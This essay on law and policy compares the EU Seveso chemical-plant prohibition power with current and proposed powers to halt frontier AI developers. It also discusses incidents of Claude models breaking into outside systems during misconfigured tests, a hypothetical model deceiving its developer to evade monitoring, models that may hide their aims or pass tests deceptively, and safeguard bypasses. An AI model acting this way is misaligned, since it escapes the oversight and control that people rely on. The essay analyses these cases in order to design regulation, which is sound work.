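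The question on prohibition now covers "establishments, installations or storage facilities, or any parts thereof", following the wording of Article 19. A ministry can no longer leave out a closed tank because the rest of the refinery kept running. But the answer must still be a number of establishments, so a refinery with three closed tanks should count once, the same as a refinery that had to shut down completely.

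This will make the new figures more consistent with each other but harder to compare with the old ones. If Germany starts counting installations that its authorities shut down after incidents, its total could rise from two to several dozen without any change in practice. Anyone comparing 2023–2026 with 2019–2022 could then mistake the change in counting for a surge in enforcement.

The European Commission has also dropped the question about other coercive measures. The old answers were poor, but without them there will be no EU-wide figures on how often authorities choose a fine or an improvement order instead of a prohibition. Member states can still comment on prohibitions and penalties in an optional field. The form has no question about the reason for a prohibition, its legal basis, its length or the result of any appeal.

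Under the improved questions on inspections, member states will have to report, for each year, how many establishments were due for an inspection and did not get one. This avoids the overlap in the old figures, where some countries counted the same site under both annual visits and systematic appraisal.

The missing details on prohibitions would take little effort to report. A list for 2019–2022 would have had 67 lines, one per establishment. Each line could have shown what the authority closed, on what ground, for how many days, and whether the plant restarted because of repairs or a court ruling.

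## Powers to stop an AI developer under current law

In December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States had a law that required officials to stop an AI developer whose safety measures were seriously deficient. The European Commission may take a model off the EU market. The US government has used export controls to force two models offline, and three US states have frontier AI laws that rely mainly on fines.

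These powers also differ in what they can stop. A developer trains a model and uses it inside the company before offering it to customers, and some dangers arise in those earlier stages. For example, thieves could steal the model during training, or engineers could lose control of it in an internal test. A power that covers only sales would come too late in those cases.

### The European Commission

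The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Only the European Commission can enforce them, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, and its enforcement powers have applied since August 2026. The power to stop a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the provision. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

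- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a developer that ignores a request can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

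The evidence for a request would usually come from an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The AI Office, the European Commission department in charge, may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can request access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. When it requests access, it must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fine for refusal.

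Seveso inspectors have similar access to a chemical plant, but they have to visit on a schedule. The AI Act has no equivalent of the yearly inspection, so the AI Office may never evaluate a model that nobody has complained about.

Under Article 93, only the request for mitigation depends on an evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission withdraw a model without testing it, but would require a test before the Commission could ask for a milder safeguard. A court would probably object, because EU measures must be proportionate and a withdrawal without test results is hard to justify. The wording could still help the Commission act quickly in an emergency.

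The list also omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission cannot use the first item to request compliance if a developer's safety framework is weak. It has to show a serious risk or justify restricting the model as necessary and appropriate.

Article 93 does not mention training or internal use. The Commission might call a pause in training a mitigation measure, but a developer that had not yet offered the model in the EU could dispute whether the power applied. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would leave it on sale elsewhere. Recall is practical when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but close to useless once users have downloaded its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

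Even if an evaluation proves a grave risk, the Commission "may" act but does not have to, whereas a Seveso authority must. The Commission can also accept commitments from the developer, make them binding and close the case. That would at least produce a formal decision, which the voluntary stops at Dutch chemical sites did not.

No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how the Commission will use its enforcement powers, because they were only four months old and the article does not require the Commission to announce its requests.

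### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they could promptly carry out a full shutdown.

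New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Under both laws, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

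Neither law gives an official an express power to halt training or deployment. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Under the RAISE Act, the developer must report this within 72 hours to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office must review the report and may pass it to the attorney general, but the Act does not let the office order the developer to take the model offline. If the developer reported on time, told the truth and followed its framework, the attorney general has no grounds to seek a penalty.

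The laws therefore mainly require developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to stop training at a certain level of danger and then carries on, it can face a fine. A framework without such a promise can still be lawful, because the developer only has to describe how it handles subjects such as risk thresholds and mitigations. New York also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer could drop a promise to pause and justify the change afterwards.

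Both legislatures acknowledged the limits of this approach, writing in the New York text and in *California SB 53* (2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A Seveso authority, by contrast, has to judge whether the operator has taken enough care.

The one ban in New York's law, in section 1428, prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. Like the optional part of Article 19, the ban can apply to a developer that has excellent safety measures but files its paperwork late, but New York's remedy for not filing is a fine of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs.

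New York's attorney general may be able to stop a developer indirectly. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws, and section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to forbid repeated or persistent illegality in business. If a developer refused for months to file its disclosure statement, a court could perhaps forbid it to operate its models in New York until it did. If a developer violated its framework, a court seems more likely to order it to comply than to halt its operations generally.

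A developer could make a good case in reply that New York lawmakers had considered court-ordered stops and decided against them. As first passed, the RAISE Act expressly authorised the attorney general to seek injunctions, as well as penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to PYMNTS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version cut the penalties by 90% and left out the injunctions.

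Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Its main addition is an annual audit in which an independent third party checks the developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

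The audits could supply evidence that regulators in California and New York will lack, because an outsider will compare the developer's documents with what it does. But SB 315 does not appear to let anyone stop training or deployment because of an auditor's findings. An audit of compliance also has the same weakness as those states' penalties, since a developer can comply fully with a poor framework.

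### The export-control order of June 2026

The clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model relied on an export law. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive told the White House he was concerned about ways to bypass the model's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, reports that officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

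On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and, by Anthropic's account, its own foreign employees, according to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

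The department could act so fast because an "is informed" letter to a company imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, as Lawfare explains. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler testified to Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

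In effect, the letter created a permit system overnight for products already on sale. The department did not have to prove that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate before the models went offline.

The legal basis was open to challenge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would support. The essay also argues that Anthropic could plausibly have invoked an exception for widely available software. The department's other basis, a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits the facts better.

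The order had a similar cause to a Seveso prohibition but a different legal ground. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic stated that the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. A Seveso authority would ask whether those safeguards were seriously deficient. The Commerce Department had to frame the problem as foreign access, although a bypass works equally well for an American user.

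That framing limits what export controls can stop. They can disrupt training at a company with many foreign engineers, because giving those engineers access counts as an export. If American staff trained a dangerous model and used it only inside the company, the controls would have little effect. The June shutdown was complete because Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone. A developer that could reliably verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

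*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order a possible misunderstanding but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process. A statute could allow a stop based on the quality of the safeguards, which would suit a case like this better than export law does.

### Voluntary commitments and requests to pause

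On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

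An auditor might persuade a board to delay a model, but the Accord gives no official the power to order a delay. That could change, since the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

In early December, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

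VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says the request came from the Trump administration and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in some current encryption, but did not announce a pause.

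On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is therefore unclear who asked for what and whether any research stopped.

VandeHei names no legal basis for the request, and none of the laws above clearly provides one. Article 93 concerns the EU market, and the state laws do not let officials halt research. Export controls could keep the findings from foreign colleagues, but American researchers could continue their work.

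Companies may still find such a request hard to refuse. In June the Commerce Department had acted about a day after officials began trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model, so a developer that declined had reason to expect consequences. The threat of a formal ban puts similar pressure on Dutch chemical companies, but they can at least read the law the authority would apply.

Informal stops may be more common than is publicly known. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release. But in July a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If VandeHei is right, officials are using a power whose grounds and limits outsiders cannot check.

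### The powers compared with Article 19

| Law or arrangement | Who can order a stop | Ground | Must or may | What can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, Article 19 | National authority | Seriously deficient measures, or late documents | Must for deficient measures, may for late documents | A site or any part of it, before or after start-up |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission, by a request backed by fines | "Necessary and appropriate" | May | A model's availability on the EU market |
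| California, SB 53 | Nobody under the Act | None; fines for false statements, missing documents or reports, and broken frameworks | No power to stop | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody under the Act; perhaps a court under general law | Missing disclosure statement or other persistent illegality | May | Perhaps development, deployment or operation in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027, audits from 2028) | Apparently nobody | Apparently none; audits and penalties | Apparently no power to stop | Apparently nothing |
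| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | National security | May | Access by foreign persons |
| White House Accord | The company itself | Its own controls and audits | Voluntary | Whatever the company chooses |
| Reported request on cryptography | Nobody, as far as is known; officials reportedly asked | Fear that AI could help break encryption | No known legal power | One line of research, if the companies agreed |

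## What a prohibition power for frontier AI would need

The closest American counterpart to Article 19 is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In October Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would leave the decision to a judge. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

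Article 19 can be short because the rest of the Directive defines the sites, places a duty on the operator and requires inspections, and because a chemical plant stays in one place. An AI law would have to supply most of this itself.

### What an order would stop

An inspector at a chemical plant can point to the unit that has to close. An AI model is a file that the developer can copy, and it may go from training to internal use to public sale within a few months. An order therefore has to name an activity, such as a training run, internal use, a public release or the use of one capability. The EU's power covers only the market, while Section 8 would also cover training and internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also mentions storage, so badly guarded model weights could be a ground for an order.

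The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise that number by regulation but could not lower it. That seems a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. The Seveso thresholds are less likely to become outdated, because the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine does not change.

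Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, as a waterworks can by keeping only 9 tonnes of chlorine. This is tolerable if someone can raise or lower the threshold.

The bill's size classes leave another gap. A developer must write a safety framework only if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a model for its own use, and sold almost nothing, would not have to write one. Section 8 would still apply to it, but officials would have few documents from which to learn that something was wrong.

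Partial bans are harder to apply to an AI model than to a chemical plant, where the chlorine bay and the warehouse are separate buildings. A model's abilities overlap, so the skill it uses to find software flaws for repair can also find them for attack. Users can also bypass filters, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did with Fable 5. An order to block one capability could therefore rely on the same safeguards whose failure prompted the order.

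A regulator would do better to restrict things that inspectors can check from outside, such as who may use the model and which networks it can reach. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. A regulator could have stopped that partner's tests until somebody had verified that they were isolated, without affecting Claude's customers.

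### A duty beyond publishing a plan

Article 5 of the Seveso Directive requires the operator to take all necessary measures and to prove that it has done so. The EU's AI Act also imposes a duty to mitigate systemic risks, but the Commission's power to withdraw a model is not tied to that duty. American state laws mainly require developers to follow their own frameworks. The FRONTIER bill would go somewhat further by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that meets federal minimum requirements.

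If the law requires a company only to follow its own policy, the company loosens its legal duty whenever it loosens the policy, even for a good reason. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticises Anthropic for dropping unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also says its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both documents as necessary for flexibility, which may be a good reason for a company to loosen its policy.

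A developer could fairly object that an open-ended duty gives it no way to know when it has done enough. Chemical companies have faced the same uncertainty since 1982, and the Dutch courts protected Shell by requiring the authority to explain why Shell's existing measures were inadequate. Federal minimum requirements would reduce the uncertainty further, though meeting them should not automatically count as fulfilling the duty.

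### How to judge whether measures are adequate

Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer's risk mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could excuse developers from adopting worthwhile safeguards. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and carries a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. A safeguard costing $100 million might cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected loss to $500 million. Read literally, the test does not require this safeguard, even though it would reduce the expected loss by 45 times its cost. A developer with a duty to take all necessary measures would have a hard time explaining why it had left the safeguard out.

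The bill sets a different threshold for an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Under that wording, the risk has to be present, but the disaster need not be close. A model that could already help someone build a biological weapon might qualify even if nobody had tried. A judge might still read "imminent" more narrowly, so Congress would do well to clarify the term.

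The threshold also depends on how dangerous the model is, rather than on the operator's safety measures, as in Article 19. A company with poor safeguards and a fairly weak model could therefore keep operating until its models became dangerous, by which point it would be late to start fixing the safeguards.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Models may simply have learned to do well on the usual tests. If so, a regulator's finding that a developer's measures were seriously deficient, or that they were adequate, could be little more than an opinion.

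That is a strong argument against a detailed safety standard today. It is weaker against a short list of gross failures, like the better entries on Romania's list. Inspectors do not need a mature science to establish that:

- nobody monitors AI agents that can change the company's own code
- a required filter is switched off for a group of users
- a test environment has an internet connection that it should not have
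- the company has never assessed the risks of a model its staff already use

Such a list would miss a model that behaved well in every test and badly afterwards. Seveso inspectors also miss hidden faults, but they can usually find out how a valve works, whereas finding out how an AI model works is still a research problem.

### Inspectors and a written record

Seveso inspectors visit on a schedule and write down what the operator must do. An AI regulator would need to be able to do the same, but in late 2026 most outside inspection of AI developers depends on the developer's consent. A supporter of independent inspection complains in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

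METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

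Inspectors should be able to see evidence that contains trade secrets, even when there is good reason not to publish it. The authority, the developer and a judge can all examine it without disclosing it to rivals. Cotra's argument for publishing as much of the evidence as possible still has force, because companies learn from each other's public reports and outside scientists can use them to judge the evaluators as well. If a regulator spent ten years shutting down models on secret evidence, the next developer would have learned nothing from those decisions about what the law required.

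Outside inspection can help even when the company is willing to investigate itself. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth only while assembling material for METR, when it came across transcripts it had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The FRONTIER bill would license independent verification organisations and require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

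The bill also gives verifiers a reason to keep a written record of the faults they find and the remedies they recommend. A verifier can lose its licence if the models it has assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

But the bill's published summary, unlike Article 19 in serious cases, does not make ignoring those demands a ground for an emergency order. A developer might face fines and still keep its model running until the risk became imminent. A sentence like the one in Article 19 would allow an order before then.

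An AI developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so it could look for a lenient one, whereas a refinery cannot choose its inspector. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The FRONTIER bill's licences and conflict-of-interest rules should help, but having the regulator assign verifiers would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones.

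### A stop that lowers the risk

Closing the inlet valve of a petrol tank immediately ends the danger of an overflow. Whether stopping an AI model works as well depends on the danger. If a model might act against its developer's wishes inside the company, switching it off works for as long as it stays off. If thieves might steal the weights, halting training does not protect the files, so the order should require better security instead. If customers are misusing a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it.

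Once users have downloaded a model's weights, a prohibition could stop the developer from hosting the model or releasing the next version, but the downloaded copies would remain in use.

An order against open weights must therefore come before the release. The FRONTIER bill gives the release of weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment and a public report. However, the developer may publish the report at the moment of release, so the weights could be downloaded before an official has read it.

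Opponents of a stop often argue that it only gives the lead to a less careful rival. That is a real drawback if the danger lies in what the rival would do with the lead. It matters much less when a model is out of control inside one company, because halting that model removes that danger whatever the rival does. Developers seem to accept that slowing down can help. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety.

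A stop can also create risks. If hospitals and banks use a model to find flaws in their software, withdrawing it overnight may leave them exposed. That is a good reason for partial bans and for identifying, before an emergency, the users who could not safely lose access.

### Ending the order, and reviewing it quickly

The FRONTIER bill is better on both points than Article 19, which leaves them to national law. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer had met them or the risk had passed. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Together they could keep a model offline for 135 days, long enough for competitors to take many of the developer's customers.

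Conditions for lifting a prohibition are harder to write for a model that may have hidden aims than for a corroded pipe, since nobody may know how to prove that the model has none. An order that required such proof could last for years. A better order would require steps the developer can take and an inspector can check, such as monitoring every internal agent or keeping the model away from the systems used to train its successor. The developer could then restart with limited access and earn full access later.

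The fixed expiry suits the provisional order, which the Secretary may issue before the evidence is complete, but it is harder to defend for a final order. A German chemical plant stays shut for as long as its measures are inadequate, regardless of the authority's workload. Under the bill, a dangerous model could return to operation on day 91 because an understaffed department had not finished its paperwork.

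Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The government could block only models that posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The court would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

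Anthropic has reason to be wary, because in June the Commerce Department forced two of the company's models offline without first proving that their safeguards were inadequate. But requiring a hearing before every stop would leave a dangerous model running while the lawyers prepared, and the judge would have to decide a technical dispute from scratch.

The FRONTIER bill lets the order take effect before the developer gets an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify it. The developer can then go to a federal court in Washington. This is the better sequence, provided "expedited" means days, because a model that escapes its developer's control during a week of legal argument may be impossible to recover, while a wrongful week offline loses the developer some revenue.

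### Developers that can move abroad

A prohibition order for frontier AI should bind the company and everyone acting for it, wherever the computers are. An order aimed at a data centre would be easy to avoid because a developer, unlike a refinery operator, can rent computers in another country and copy the model there, perhaps within hours.

The FRONTIER bill partly does this by covering any developer that operates in "interstate or foreign commerce" with the United States. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion over a year, and wilful violations would be crimes. A $3.65 billion penalty would be heavy for a company with revenue of $5 billion, but a company that expected a model to earn it $50 billion might consider paying.

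The bill could do little against a foreign developer with no American customers, staff or assets, and a European order would have the same limit. A government could still restrict what such a developer buys, especially chips, but these restrictions work slowly and do nothing about a model that already exists.

A developer could move abroad to escape a national prohibition, but the leading American developers depend on American staff, investors and customers, so moving would hurt them much more than a short stop would. Cotra argues that lasting safety standards would have to apply across the industry and across borders. Until such standards exist, an American prohibition power would still cover several of the most capable developers.

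### Duty or discretion

Article 19 of the Seveso III Directive requires member states to prohibit the use of an establishment when its safety measures are seriously deficient, and allows them to do so when documents are late. Section 8 allows the Secretary to act but does not require it, even after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

Even if the threshold is vague, a duty to prohibit operation stops officials from finding a serious deficiency and then only imposing a fine. This matters more for AI developers than for most refineries, because a leading developer may also supply the armed forces or employ many of the experts the government consults. An official under pressure from a minister can answer that the law requires the prohibition.

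As with chemical plants, officials may describe a fault in milder words to avoid the duty to prohibit operation, especially if a ban would take a model away from millions of users. Partial bans reduce this temptation because officials have to defend only the restriction that the fault requires.

The main argument for discretion is that the evidence is hard to interpret. METR reports that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. An official with such evidence might reasonably prefer closer monitoring to a stop, or might know of a threat abroad that made a stop unwise. A rigid duty to prohibit could force a national shutdown because someone misread the evidence.

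Discretion also makes it easier to treat developers unequally. Hashim describes Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that wants to protect itself after a capricious executive targeted it. A government free to choose could shut down a critic's model and leave an ally's running. A duty to prohibit makes it harder to spare the ally, but only an independent court can deal with a prohibition aimed at a critic.

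Officials should probably be free to judge the evidence and choose the scope of an order, but be required to issue one once they have found a serious deficiency. They should also have to reach a decision. Under the bill, a verifier must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the published summary gives no deadline for the Secretary's reply. A duty to reply in writing within ten days, with reasons, would at least prevent the Secretary from leaving a warning unread.

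### The METR review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of mid-July, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

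Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

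The review is limited evidence. METR calls the review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

The optional part of Article 19, which allows prohibition when an operator has not submitted required information on time, would not help a regulator here, because Anthropic had produced its report and METR objected to the argument in it.

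Whether the mandatory part would apply is harder to decide. A developer with a duty like Article 5 would have to prove that its measures were sufficient, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic had not done so. The remark about monitoring also concerns the measure itself, as well as the report's description of it. But a serious deficiency should be one that affects the risk of a major accident, and METR thought a catastrophe unlikely with these models. A chemical plant with doubtful alarms but very little in its tanks is in a similar position. On this evidence alone, a regulator could hardly justify shutting down the July models, and a court would probably annul the order.

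The next model would be a different case. If the risk is low because the models cannot do enough damage, that argument will no longer hold once they can. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. An authority could therefore inspect the monitoring, list the necessary improvements and forbid the internal use of a substantially more capable model until Anthropic had made them. Article 19 covers "bringing into use" as well as use, so an AI version of it would fit this case well.

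A prohibition power should apply as soon as a company uses a model internally. One of the models in the report, known only as Model 2, was for internal use, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. An authority that could act only on public releases could not have prohibited its use.

In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR can only publish its opinion, whereas a Seveso authority could have turned the May criticism into a list of required actions and treated a serious failure to carry them out as evidence for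 a prohibition.

The same risk report disclosed a much clearer failure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A well-written safety report would not have made up for the missing filters.

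| Finding | Kind of fault | Mandatory part of Article 19 | Optional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Weak proof, with signs of weak monitoring | Probably not for the July models; possibly for a more capable successor | No |
| Bioweapon filters off for contractors | Missing safeguard | Possibly for that traffic, until Anthropic switched the filters on | No |
| Security tests connected to the internet | Failed isolation | Possibly for that partner's tests, until somebody verified the isolation | No |
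| No risk assessment at all (invented case) | Missing document, and probably missing analysis | Yes, if the developer does not know its own risks | Yes, after the deadline |

A prohibition power also needs timely inspection, as the filters show. Once Anthropic had corrected the fault, an authority had nothing left to prohibit, and one that learned of the fault from the August report could at most have imposed a fine. An inspector who tested the filters on every route into the model in June 2025 could have stopped the contractor traffic ten months earlier.

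### The argument over licences

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before it trained, used or released a model above some threshold. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI efforts and be able to revoke their licences. The FRONTIER bill licenses verifiers but lets developers start without permission.

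The main attraction of a prohibition power, as with chemical plants, is an examination before start-up. For AI, the examination could also come before anyone outside the company has a copy of the weights. If Cotra is right that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, there is some case for making the developer wait until it can show more.

Her account of the science also supports the opposite conclusion. A regulator that licenses a model tells the public that someone competent has found it safe enough, and nobody can yet make that finding reliably for loss of control. Without good tests, a regulator would either approve almost everything, which would give false comfort, or approve almost nothing, which would amount to a ban. An authority needs much less expertise to look for switched-off filters than to certify that a model has no hidden aims.

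Under a prohibition power, ignorance works in the developer's favour, because a model that nobody understands stays in use. Whether it is worse to delay a model wrongly or to allow it wrongly depends on the model. Delay is probably the worse mistake for another modest chatbot, but wrongly allowing a system that could do most of its developer's research without supervision could be far worse than delaying it.

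Critics also fear that licences would protect the largest companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), count licensing among policies that try to limit who can build powerful AI. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce, concentrate the market and make society depend on a few points of failure. A $20 million application would cost a company earning $20 billion 0.1% of its revenue, and one earning $100 million 20%.

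A government could exempt smaller developers, as the FRONTIER bill does in its rules on verifiers. This protects competition but also exempts small companies with dangerous models, including a laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing. A prohibition power works better because it can apply to every developer while costing small ones nothing unless there is a serious fault.

### Three designs

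| Situation | Prohibition alone | Licence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model about to enter internal use | Developer may start unless the authority acts in time | Developer waits for approval | Developer waits for approval |
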